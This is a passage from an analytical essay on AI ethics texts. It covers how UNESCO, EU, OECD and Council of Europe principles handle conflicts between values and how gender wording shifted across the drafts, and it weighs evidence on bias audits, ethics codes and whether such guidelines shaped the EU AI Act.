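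Relational ethics doesn't settle how the register should work either. On van Norren's view, a region might enrol people by default if each community had first discussed the plan and agreed, and if insurers and other outsiders couldn't see the records. Default enrolment lets people leave, as Amugongo and colleagues want, but it skips the informed consent they also want. A Catholic could support the register as a condition for everyone's health and still argue that local clinics should run it.

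The region's officials could quote any of the main texts for either method:

| Text | In favour of asking first | In favour of default enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft | People should give informed consent | Citizens should be able to opt out when public bodies process their data automatically |
| EU guidelines | Respect for human autonomy | AI should benefit all human beings |
| Montreal Declaration | People should have extensive control over their data | AI should increase well-being |
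| OECD Recommendation | Privacy and autonomy | Well-being |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Informed consent | Other legal grounds for using data; the benefit of all |

The UNESCO entry depends on how one reads a clause in the Recommendation that requires a valid legal basis for using personal data, "including informed consent". The clause could mean that consent is always necessary or that it is one acceptable basis among several.

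UNESCO's experts wrote in September 2020 that trade-offs between principles were "inevitable" but that people should make them "without compromising other principles", which is impossible if the trade-off is real. The final version more cautiously says only that there "may be tensions", which call for a "contextual assessment", and that any limit on human rights must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

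The word "necessary" helps somewhat, because it prompts officials to look for a less intrusive method. The region could have doctors ask every patient at their next appointment whether they want to join. If everyone answered, about 900,000 people would join and nobody would take part unwillingly. Default enrolment would then be hard to justify as necessary. But healthy people may not see a doctor for years, and the model would miss more cases while the region waited for them. The officials would still have to decide how long a delay to accept.

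Legislators have had to weigh the common good against individual autonomy. Under the EU's 2025 regulation on health data, researchers can reuse patients' records unless the patients opt out, and member states may override the opt-out for certain public purposes.

### Stating the conflict or leaving it open

As early as April 2020, UNESCO's staff asked the experts in a background paper how to resolve "conflicting interpretations of essentially contested concepts" and noted that existing texts left it unclear which principles should come first. Scholars have suggested two opposite responses to this problem.

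Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that drafters should state the tensions openly and people should then work through them in particular cases. One of their examples is the conflict between using data to improve services and respecting individuals' privacy and autonomy. In a longer report the same year, they distinguished true dilemmas, in which two values conflict whatever anyone does, from conflicts that arise only because of current technology or institutions.

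Applying this method to the register would lead officials to notice that much of the conflict comes from relying on forms that people don't return, and that asking patients in person would reduce it. A general call to respect both autonomy and the common good wouldn't lead them to notice either point.

Deciding case by case gives a lot of power to whoever runs the case. The health authority wants the data, so it has a reason to present the choice as privacy against saving lives and to leave out the third method. Two neighbouring regions could also reach opposite answers, and a patient who moved between them would gain or lose a right for no good reason. Stating a tension openly is an improvement only if someone other than the data's main user helps resolve it.

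The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends leaving fundamental disagreements unresolved. In the 1990s he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on the deepest reasons for it, like the ideological opponents who agreed on human rights in Maritain's story. This saves time and shows respect for people whose basic beliefs differ. It also lets people agree to ban secret facial recognition without anyone having to concede a religious argument.

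Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, makes a similar case for AI principles across cultures. Fairness may rest on equal rights in one tradition, on social harmony in Confucian thought and on divine justice in Islamic law. Younas thinks these differences are acceptable because what matters is "not identical framing" but a shared recognition of which ethical questions deserve attention. Younas cites recurring themes in a database of more than 100 sets of principles as evidence. However, these themes come from Younas's own reading of the database's keywords. People can also agree that fairness deserves attention and still disagree about every case.

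Sunstein's argument doesn't fit most AI principles very well. He mainly defended agreement on particular decisions without agreement on the theory behind them. Drafters of AI principles usually agree on "autonomy" and "the benefit of all" but not on particular decisions, such as what the region should do with its register. Sunstein discussed this kind of agreement too and observed that constitutions depend on it. A country can adopt a right to free speech before its citizens agree on whether it protects flag-burning, because courts will decide that later and other courts will follow them. Nobody settles such questions for a voluntary text like UNESCO's, so each hospital interprets it for itself and may never learn what other hospitals decided.

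Whittlestone's and Sunstein's advice is therefore more compatible than it looks, because drafters can leave the foundations open, as Sunstein recommends, and still answer a few hard cases. UNESCO's members did this when they agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, although they probably would not have agreed on what makes someone a person. A group that can't agree about the register could at least specify who decides, which reasons they must publish, and what happens to people's data in the meantime. Even that would be hard for 193 states to negotiate, since some would see an independent decision-maker as a threat. But an official who had to publish reasons would find it harder to quote only the half of the text that suited the health authority.

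## Gender equality in the text and in measurement

In April 2020, UNESCO's staff advised the experts drafting the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI to make gender equality a separate principle. Other drafters often treated gender inequality as one kind of bias in data and algorithms. In its background paper, UNESCO argued that this was too narrow, because women also need access to training and to roles as developers, researchers and company leaders. An employer could remove all bias from its hiring software and still receive applications almost entirely from men.

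Neither the experts nor the member states took this advice. Gender equality is not among the four values and ten principles in the adopted Recommendation. The principle of fairness mentions "girls and women" once, in a list of groups with specific needs, which is close to what the staff had warned against. Gender has a policy chapter instead. In a brochure on the Recommendation, UNESCO presents such chapters as the text's main strength, because policymakers can use them to turn values into action. But the gender chapter mostly covers what governments should do, and a company that reads only the values and principles will find little about women.

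### From scattered measures to a chapter

The first version of the Recommendation, from May 2020, had no chapter on gender. UNESCO's experts spread their proposals on the subject across passages on diversity, jobs, education and research. For example, they proposed that governments offer women and girls mentors and protection from harassment, and consider employment programmes for women "if feasible". In September the experts collected most of these proposals in one chapter, dropped "if feasible", and added a proposal for dedicated public funding.

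The chapter became firmer in 2021. The September draft told governments to ensure that AI did not widen existing gaps between women and men in areas such as pay, leadership, education and unpaid care. In the final version, UNESCO's members also told them to eliminate those gaps. They wrote that governments "must", rather than "should", ensure that AI does not violate the human rights of girls and women.

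Meanwhile, the wording on sexual orientation and gender identity became vaguer:

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds related to sex or gender | Gender, sexual orientation | Sex, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity | Gender |
| End of the list | No general phrase | "Or other status" | "Any other grounds" |
| Whom to protect from violence | No passage on this | Girls, women "and all other types of gender identities" | Girls, women and "under-represented groups" |
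| Sensitive personal data | No list | Includes "sexual life" | Includes gender and "any other characteristics" |

Member states added race and colour, which UNESCO's experts had left out of the list of grounds in September, but kept only one of the four grounds related to sex or gender.

The other three were not on the list that a working group wrote in April 2021 and delegates finally approved. The rapporteur's report for UNESCO doesn't name the states that wanted them removed. More than 60 countries still punish same-sex relations, and any of them could have objected to a text that mentioned sexual orientation.

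The change to the passage on data could matter most in those countries. If a dating app leaks its records, a gay user there may face prison. The September draft would have made clear that such records need extra security. Under the final wording, someone has to argue that they count as data on "other characteristics".

### What "any other grounds" allows

A government that wants to protect gay and transgender people can argue that "any other grounds" includes them. This argument has good precedents. The European Convention on Human Rights names neither sexual orientation nor gender identity, but the European Court of Human Rights has applied the Convention's ban on discrimination to both. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee used a different argument, holding that a treaty's ban on discrimination by "sex" covered sexual orientation. Governments can't use that argument with UNESCO's list,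 because UNESCO's members removed "sex" from it.

A government that opposes such protection can point to the drafting history and argue that states never agreed to the words, since they removed them after experts had put them in. Lawyers consult drafting history when a text is unclear.

The inclusive reading is stronger, because delegates who wanted a closed list could have ended it after "disability", and "any" is very broad. But no court interprets a voluntary text, so each government can act on its own reading. If hiring software rejects a transgender woman because the name on her diploma doesn't match her passport, one labour ministry could treat this as discrimination under the Recommendation and another as a paperwork problem.

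UNESCO itself has used the broader reading. Its 2024 study with the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, tested how language models wrote about women and gay people. When researchers asked models to complete a sentence beginning "a gay person is", about 70% of completions from Meta's Llama 2 and 60% from OpenAI's GPT-2 were negative. Both models are now obsolete, but the study shows that UNESCO's staff can measure discrimination based on sexual orientation, a ground that member states would not name.

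### Russia and "gender diversity"

Delegates discussed gender at length between the two formal sessions of 2021. They agreed to keep the emphasis on women and girls, who face particular difficulties in AI, and noted that gender is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. In June, Russia reopened a paragraph that calls for "gender diversity" in AI research, proposing either to replace the phrase with "gender equality" or to add "boys and men". The other states refused, and Russia asked the rapporteur to record that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept.

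The phrase had been in the text since May 2020. In context it most naturally means employing more women, because the paragraph then proposes incentives for girls and women. Replacing it with "gender equality" would have changed little for a university following this advice, but would have removed one of the few phrases someone could cite in support of non-binary researchers.

Adding boys and men could have had a larger practical effect. If they had also qualified for the incentives, a university could have spent the money recruiting more men into departments that were already mostly male.

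The majority therefore won the argument over an ambiguous phrase after the explicit references to gender identity had already been removed. Russia lost that argument, but the adopted text was still much closer to its position than the experts' draft had been.

### How other texts word it

Most other drafters gave gender less space than UNESCO did:

| Text | Where gender appears | Role |
|---|---|---|
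| EU guidelines, 2019 | Women are among the groups at risk of exclusion; systems should be usable regardless of gender | Part of fairness |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | "Reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities" | One item in a list of benefits |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Preamble, objectives and a policy chapter | A policy goal |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Preamble and the article on equality | Part of a legal duty |

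These differences affect how much a text demands. An advertising system might show an engineering job to nine men for every woman because nine in ten engineers are men. Under the EU guidelines, the company should avoid unfair bias, but it might argue that the system adds none because it merely reflects the profession. That argument fails under the OECD's wording, which is about reducing inequality, because repeating an inequality doesn't reduce it. But the OECD mentions this only as an example of the good that AI can do, so the company could point to other benefits. UNESCO's members want governments to eliminate the gap, so any demand on the company would have to come from its government.

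Late in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, negotiators had not yet agreed on a preamble paragraph that mentioned gender equality. A draft from December 2023, reproduced by Treaty Database, shows the paragraph in square brackets. The final preamble lists "gender equality and the empowerment of all women and girls" among the goals that AI could promote. The treaty also obliges its parties to ensure that activities involving AI respect equality, "including gender equality". A legal study, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists non-discrimination among the treaty's principles but does not list gender equality separately.

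The treaty bans discrimination in its application "on any ground" without listing any. This spared negotiators the dispute that UNESCO's members had, but someone who claims discrimination on a controversial ground still has to persuade a national authority that the ban covers it.

The treaty also lets each country choose how to cover private employers. Equinet (2024), the network of European bodies that deal with discrimination, regretted that the negotiators had not required private companies' use of AI to be fully consistent with human rights. It pointed out that national and EU laws against discrimination already bind these companies.

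### Budgets, head counts and bias tests

UNESCO's gender chapter contains several checkable measures. It says governments should set aside public money for "gender-responsive schemes" and include a gender action plan in their digital policies. They should also support women as founders, researchers and managers in AI, steer public funds to organisations where women are well represented, and keep stereotypes out of AI systems.

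The UNESCO text gives no amounts, percentages or deadlines, so a government could fund one coding camp for girls and claim to have complied. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries published in 2024, found that only 24 had government frameworks dealing with gender equality and AI. The survey came less than three years after the Recommendation, and it can't show whether the 24 acted because of UNESCO.

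The reported share of women in AI depends on whom one counts, so it can change with the definition even when the workforce doesn't. The World Economic Forum put women at 22% of AI professionals in 2018. In 2023, using data from the job network LinkedIn, it reported about 30%, up four percentage points from 2016. The two reports can't cover the same group, since the share would have had to fall from about 26% in 2016 to 22% in 2018 and then jump to 30%. A count by the company Element AI and the magazine *Wired* found that only 12% of researchers at three leading machine-learning conferences were women.

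Tests of AI systems have produced the clearest results on gender equality. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An average for all women would have hidden much of this gap.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first study had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicly naming companies helped, although the unnamed companies may have differed in other ways. No ethics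 text required the test, but UNESCO's members recommend labelling data by gender, which makes such tests easier.

*Gender Shades* also sorted everyone into two genders, as did the programs it tested. A program could get a perfect score and still misclassify every non-binary person, because neither of its two labels would be correct.

Compulsory tests don't always produce results either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish how often the tools select people of each sex and race. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit may mean that an employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

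UNESCO has also set up Women4Ethical AI, a network that began with 17 women from universities, companies, regulators and campaign groups. They advise governments and companies, share research, and contribute to the collection of good practices that the Recommendation calls for. Their work may help an official who doesn't know how to start writing a gender action plan. The network's effect on women's jobs or on AI products is much harder to measure, because others decide whether to use its advice.

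### Four hundred jobs

Even an employer with good data has to decide what equality means. In this invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for 400 jobs. The employer's software uses their records to decide who is qualified:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to the records | 300 | 500 |
| Hired under equal numbers | 200 (67% of the qualified) | 200 (40% of the qualified) |
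| Hired under equal chances for the qualified | 150 (50% of the qualified) | 250 (50% of the qualified) |

The employer can't both hire equal numbers of men and women and give all qualified applicants the same chance, because more men than women are qualified according to the records. If it hires equal numbers, a qualified man has a much lower chance of being hired than a qualified woman. If it gives all qualified applicants the same chance, it hires 100 more men than women.

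A bias test won't settle what gender equality means, because each test is based on a particular definition of it. American regulators have long compared the shares of applicants hired from each group and, as a rule of thumb, looked more closely if one share is less than four fifths of the other. If equal numbers of women and men apply, and giving qualified applicants equal chances means hiring 15% of the women and 25% of the men, the ratio is 0.6 and the employer fails. Hiring equal numbers of women and men would pass. A test that compared only qualified applicants would pass the employer that gave them equal chances and fail the one that hired equal numbers.

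An employer could use the UNESCO Recommendation to defend either hiring equal numbers of men and women or treating every applicant the same. The Recommendation says governments should correct "unequal representation in certain professions" and encourage private funding based on "affirmative action principles", which favours equal numbers. It also says they should support women's "equal career development" and prevent discrimination of any kind, which a rejected man could cite too.

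The records may also understate how many women are qualified. The software may mark people down for career breaks, which women take more often to look after children, or rely on ratings from managers who underrate women. If it has wrongly rejected 100 capable women, 400 women and 500 men are actually qualified. Giving qualified women and men equal chances would then mean choosing about 178 women and 222 men. If it has wrongly rejected 200, 500 women and 500 men are qualified, and both rules lead to 200 women and 200 men.

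Much of the dispute is therefore about why the records differ. People who blame biased records can support equal numbers as a correction, while those who blame unequal schooling may prefer equal chances now and more spending on girls' education, although this doesn't help the women applying today. The employer could learn more by asking people who can't see applicants' names or career breaks to reassess a sample of the rejected women and men.

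Courts have narrowed the choice in some places. Under EU law, an employer may favour women over equally qualified men in jobs where women are under-represented, provided it considers each candidate individually. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule requiring universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. An EU employer in the example would need to know how well qualified the 800 people were before it could hire 200 women and 200 men. UNESCO's members use the term "gender equality" without attaching such a rule to it.

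Gender identity adds a statistical problem. If ten more applicants are non-binary and the records rate four of them as qualified, hiring one more of those four raises the success rate for qualified non-binary applicants by 25 percentage points. With such small numbers, the employer can't tell bias from chance. It would have to combine several years of data or examine individual complaints.

### Objections from two directions

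Some governments accept equality between women and men but reject any idea of gender that goes beyond two sexes. They argue that an international text shouldn't introduce a concept missing from their own law, especially one that some of their citizens reject on religious grounds. Another argument is that analysts who stop recording sex may miss the disadvantage women often face because they become pregnant or because employers expect them to. UNESCO's members strengthened this argument somewhat when they dropped "sex" and kept only "gender".

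The reply is that a ban on discrimination doesn't require a government to endorse the beliefs or identities it protects. A government can forbid employers to reject applicants for being Buddhist without taking a view on Buddhism. It could likewise forbid hiring software to reject applicants for being transgender while still listing only two sexes on its passports. Analysts can record sex and gender identity separately where both matter.

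This reply works well for individual complaints but less well for statistics, because an official who counts non-binary applicants has to put the category on a form, and a government may see this as recognition.

Designers can sometimes avoid the question. In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary, transgender researcher, describes going through American airport scanners. An officer pressed a button for male or female, and the software flagged any part of the body that didn't match its model for that sex. In 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration announced that it would replace the software with a version that didn't need the officer to choose. People who disagree about gender could then use the same scanner. A hiring audit can't avoid the question, because it needs to compare groups.

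Some feminist scholars make almost the opposite complaint, that drafters count women without redistributing power. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue in *Data Feminism* (2020) that words such as "bias" and "fairness" locate the problem in individual people or technical systems. They prefer words such as "oppression" and "equity", which draw attention to who holds power and how they came to hold it. On this view, a company could employ equal numbers of women and men as engineers and still sell software that times every visit by low-paid home carers. Most of these carers are women, and the equal hiring would give them no more say over their work.

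Defenders of the UNESCO text can reply that its gender chapter goes well beyond head counts to cover pay, harassment, seats on company boards and the unequal division of unpaid care. Counting can also expose the powerful, as when *Gender Shades* embarrassed three large companies into fixing their products.

The critics still have a point about who gets to act, because the gender chapter gives governments a long list of tasks but gives the women affected no way to demand that anyone carry them out. Elsewhere, the Recommendation does say that people should have an effective remedy against discrimination by algorithms. An easy way to challenge her schedule would help a carer more than learning that half the engineers were women.

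### Disputes since 2021

The United States now takes a position close to the one Russia took at UNESCO. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes. In July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO, which it had rejoined in 2023. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The State Department complained that UNESCO promoted "divisive social and cultural causes" and paid too much attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also objected to the admission of Palestine as a member state. It did not mention the AI Recommendation or its language on gender as a reason for leaving. But gender equality is one of the 17 goals, and the order on two sexes makes it likely that the department counted gender among the divisive causes.

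The link was more direct in January 2026, when Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality. Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed "gender equity" campaigns among his complaints about such bodies. The departures could make it easier for the remaining members to agree on gender language, but any text they adopt would have less influence on the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

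European states disagree as well. Hungary and Slovakia both amended their constitutions in 2025 to recognise only two sexes. The European Commission (2025) proposed a common EU position on a new Council of Europe recommendation about equality and AI. The Republic of Bulgaria (2025) attached a statement to the EU's decision, affirming its commitment to equality but citing a 2018 ruling by its Constitutional Court. The court had found the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women unconstitutional, largely because of the convention's concept of gender.

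Despite the objection, the Council of Europe's member governments adopted the non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026) on 4 March 2026. A joint committee of experts on gender equality and on discrimination had prepared it. According to the Council of Europe (2026), it covers equality, "including gender equality", throughout the life of an AI system. It emphasises transparency, explanations and legal remedies so that people can recognise discrimination and act against it. This emphasis partly meets the feminist objection, because it concerns what an affected person can do rather than how many women a company employs.

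The governments adopted a second recommendation the same day, on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first international standard on accountability for such violence. The organisation has also published guidelines on AI for national equality bodies, which often handle discrimination complaints. The guidelines are listed on its page *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*.

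Bulgaria's statement has limited legal effect at work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that dismissing someone for changing sex is sex discrimination, and this binds Bulgarian employers regardless of their government's position on the word "gender". A transgender woman in Sofia who loses her job after an automated assessment can rely on that ruling. A non-binary colleague who has not changed sex has a less certain claim, so the dispute over wording matters more to people in that position.

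## Testing whether a finished text guides decisions

An ethics text guides a decision if people who follow it sometimes choose differently from people who have never read it. Measuring this takes experiments or field studies, but a reader can learn a good deal by asking five questions about the wording:

- **Does it rank its principles or give a procedure for conflicts?** If it does neither, people can defend almost any choice by quoting the principle that suits them.
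- **Does it rule anything out?** A ban tells people when to stop, and others can notice if they don't.
- **Does it name who must act?** If it doesn't, the developer and the buyer can each wait for the other.
- **Can anyone detect a breach?** An outsider needs a standard specific enough to break and some way of seeing what the organisation did.
- **Does it record what its authors disagreed on?** Readers who know that a phrase covers up a dispute won't rely on it to settle one.

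Drafters can have good reasons for doing badly on one of these tests. In comments on the EU draft, Loi accepted that any fixed rule for resolving conflicts between principles would be more controversial than a list of principles. Loi asked instead for a procedure for weighing principles when people disagree, or at least an open acknowledgement that balancing them by intuition has limits.

### The EU guidelines and the UNESCO Recommendation

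| Question | EU guidelines, 2019 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or procedure? | No ranking. Identify the conflict, weigh the risks, document the reasons, and stop if no trade-off is acceptable | Human rights limit every trade-off. Otherwise, a "contextual assessment" |
| Anything ruled out? | Trading away human dignity, but no particular use of AI | Social scoring, mass surveillance, and legal personality for AI |
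| Who must act? | Developers and deployers | Mostly governments. Everyone else is an "AI actor" |
| Can anyone detect a breach? | Only if the organisation allows an audit or publishes its self-assessment | Mainly through governments' own reports |
| Disagreements recorded? | A general notice, and a footnote on long-term risks | None in the text, some in the rapporteur's report |

When values conflict, the UNESCO and EU texts are useful to different people. UNESCO's members took their conditions for limiting rights from human rights law, so an official and a campaigner who disagree about whether a measure is "necessary" can both look at how courts have used the word. But many conflicts inside a company don't involve limiting anyone's rights. For example, an email provider that explains exactly how its spam filter works is transparent but also helps spammers. The EU procedure at least requires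 the provider to write down its reasons for disclosing or withholding the details. UNESCO recommends "social dialogue", ethical deliberation, due diligence and impact assessment, but doesn't specify who decides if the dialogue fails.

The UNESCO text is stronger on bans than the EU guidelines. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes its statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The news agency IPS pointed out in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that the states that adopted this line include some known to use AI for such surveillance. They could agree to it partly because the Recommendation doesn't define social scoring or mass surveillance. A government that puts face-recognition cameras in every railway station can say that it is looking for suspects, not conducting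 mass surveillance. A journalist can still ask it to explain the difference, whereas the EU guidelines would only require it to document its trade-off.

The EU's experts were clearer than UNESCO about who should act. Developers should build the requirements into their systems, deployers should check that the systems they use meet them, and the public should be able to ask for both. UNESCO defines an AI actor as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from research to disassembly, including end-users. So if a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the teenager and the company that built it are both AI actors. UNESCO's policy chapters are much more precise about who should act because they mostly address governments.

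Neither text gives outsiders a reliable way to detect a breach. Companies don't have to publish their answers to the EU checklist. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but governments write these reports themselves, so one that practises mass surveillance would have to disclose its own breach.

### An experiment with software developers

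A text could do well on all five questions and still change nothing if people ignore it. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested a professional code for computing, not a set of AI principles. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and showed them a short version. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most based on developers' real dilemmas, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

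Seeing the ethics code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) would have written software to cheat the test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who didn't see it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the Volkswagen case, given the 95% margin of error, the code could have made professionals anywhere from 13 percentage points less willing to cheat to 24 points more willing. In other situations the code had little room to help. Asked whether they would copy company data to a personal hard drive or stay late at work, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code chose to stay late. The comparison group had also just been told that their employer cared about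 ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to that message. Participants also had nothing at stake, since they were only saying what they would do.

McNamara and colleagues also cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions, mostly in business. Six found fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two found no significant effect. The evidence as a whole gives drafters reason to doubt that handing developers a code will change much, but it doesn't prove that codes never work.

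A side result may be more useful to drafters. When the researchers asked students whether they recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Still, developers may remember a familiar disaster longer than a principle, so the result is a reason to regret that the AI HLEG ran out of time for its case studies.

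### What practitioners do with the guidance

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared advice on involving stakeholders with what people who build AI do in practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, excluding documents by companies. The documents gave five main reasons for involving outsiders: to share power over decisions, understand the setting, anticipate risks, build understanding and trust, and allow public scrutiny.

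The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The practitioners consulted people mainly to please customers or comply with rules. For example, a company that makes scheduling software for hospital cleaners might interview the managers who will buy it but not the cleaners. Kallina and colleagues conclude that established practice largely fails to serve the aims in the guidance, and that commercial pressure discourages companies from doing more.

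The advice that AI teams should "involve stakeholders" is easy to misread, partly because it sounds like something companies already do. Software developers have worked closely with customers for decades because it makes products sell better, so a manager can honestly say that her team has always involved stakeholders. Guidance that told teams to interview people who will never pay for the product would be harder to misread.

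The study can't show whether the guidance had any effect, because it didn't compare practitioners who had read it with those who hadn't. Practice might be even further from these aims without the guidance. The sample is also imperfect because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through a paid survey site with no filter for AI practitioners, so they had to rely on screening questions.

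In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (October 2026) describe training built around the seven EU requirements. They cite a survey from the same year in which practitioners had particular trouble turning requirements into design measures. In their own pilot sessions, participants struggled with the earlier step of matching a problem they had found to a requirement. For example, software that profiles employees' behaviour could raise concerns about privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, and the choice among these depends partly on who is assessing it.

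Prégent and Grinbaum's solution is a three-hour session in which groups of up to seven people work through a realistic case. Participants pick the most serious problems, link them to requirements and choose from a list of possible measures. They must also defend trade-offs, such as keeping detailed logs, which make a system easier to audit but put people's privacy at risk. Prégent and Grinbaum report lessons from running the sessions but not whether engineers who attend go on to build different systems.

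Judging by their work, engineers can't apply the guidelines' seven requirements without a lot of extra help, but trainers still find the list useful for organising a discussion seven years after the AI HLEG wrote it.

### The case against principles

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, explained in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) why principles might work in medicine and fail in AI. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them duties. They have long-standing professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose their licence. AI developers have little of this. Ratti's defence of the medical principles, that they belong to a morality common to everyone, explains why principles apply to developers but doesn't answer Mittelstadt's question of what would make developers follow them.

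Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless, because they are too vague to apply; isolated, because the companies and university courses around them mostly ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to people who break them. Hagendorff also asked whether guidelines affect decisions and answered, "No, most often not". The usual penalties are a damaged reputation or exclusion from a professional body, which Hagendorff considered too weak to worry a company. But Hagendorff approached the question theoretically and found almost no research on how anyone put the guidelines into practice.

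The charge of "ethics washing" is about motive as well as effect. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies embrace ethics because it is easier to live with than law. He set conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including independent outside oversight, published reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens if the commitment conflicts with the law. Hagendorff similarly argues that companies can point to their membership in the Partnership on AI, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, whenever someone proposes to regulate them.

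Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepted that companies misuse the language of ethics but warned against dismissing ethics for that reason. Critics need moral arguments too. Someone who says a company should not sell software to a secret police force is making an ethical claim, and needs that claim most where the sale is legal.

Munn's three complaints are mostly about whether principles change what developers do, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think they do on their own. But legislators, judges and employees also read these texts and can sometimes act on them.

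### From guidelines to law

The EU AI Act refers to the AI HLEG's guidelines in several recitals. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the group's "seven non-binding ethical principles", which the group had called requirements, but omits the four principles from which the group had derived them.

Courts use recitals to interpret the binding articles of the EU AI Act. Lawmakers also wanted the seven principles to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct under the Act. Societal and environmental well-being, which the Commission had judged too vague for the binding part, therefore returned as a voluntary aim.

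There is good evidence that the guidelines shaped the law's content. The Act's binding articles on human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency closely match four of the guidelines' seven requirements. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission described its requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the guidelines. It also credits the group's work with shaping its concept of trustworthy AI. The Commission has some interest in praising a group it appointed, but anyone can check the match by comparing the two texts.

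It is much harder to show that the guidelines caused the EU to legislate at all. Von der Leyen promised a law only three months after they came out, and the Commission had other motives, such as preventing member states from passing 27 different laws. The United States endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019, but Congress had still passed no general AI law when the EU's Act entered into force in 2024. The EU issued both guidelines and binding rules, and the guidelines worked partly as a trial run, although Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts regulators that mostly issued guidelines with the EU, which chose binding rules "instead".

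Since February 2025 the Act has also banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring and facial recognition. The group left out such bans, so they must have come from elsewhere, such as the group's later policy recommendations, campaigners or the European Parliament.

If companies supported the guidelines to avoid a law, they failed in Europe. They may still have been ethics washing, because a failed attempt to avoid regulation is still an attempt, and the law might have been stricter or come earlier without it. But the law's passage is evidence against the stronger claim that ethics texts generally prevent regulation. It is also consistent with Mittelstadt's argument, which was about principles *alone*. Once a regulator could fine companies, some of the same requirements had the enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing.

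The clearest case of copying is the Act's definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques. The final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which is almost word for word the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. The Council of Europe's negotiators used nearly the same words in their treaty. Such specific wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, so lawmakers almost certainly took it from the OECD. The EU probably influenced the OECD's definition too, because the Commission takes part in the OECD's work, and Euractiv reported that the OECD had updated its definition partly to inform the Act.

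A shared definition of AI is a poor test of whether ethical principles matter. It determines which software a law covers but doesn't require anyone to treat people fairly. Governments also have a practical reason to share a definition, since a company that sells the same product in 40 countries would rather not have to check in each one whether it counts as AI.

### A commitment that disappeared

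Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The principles may therefore have influenced a very large decision, or they may have given Google a respectable reason to leave a competition it expected to lose.

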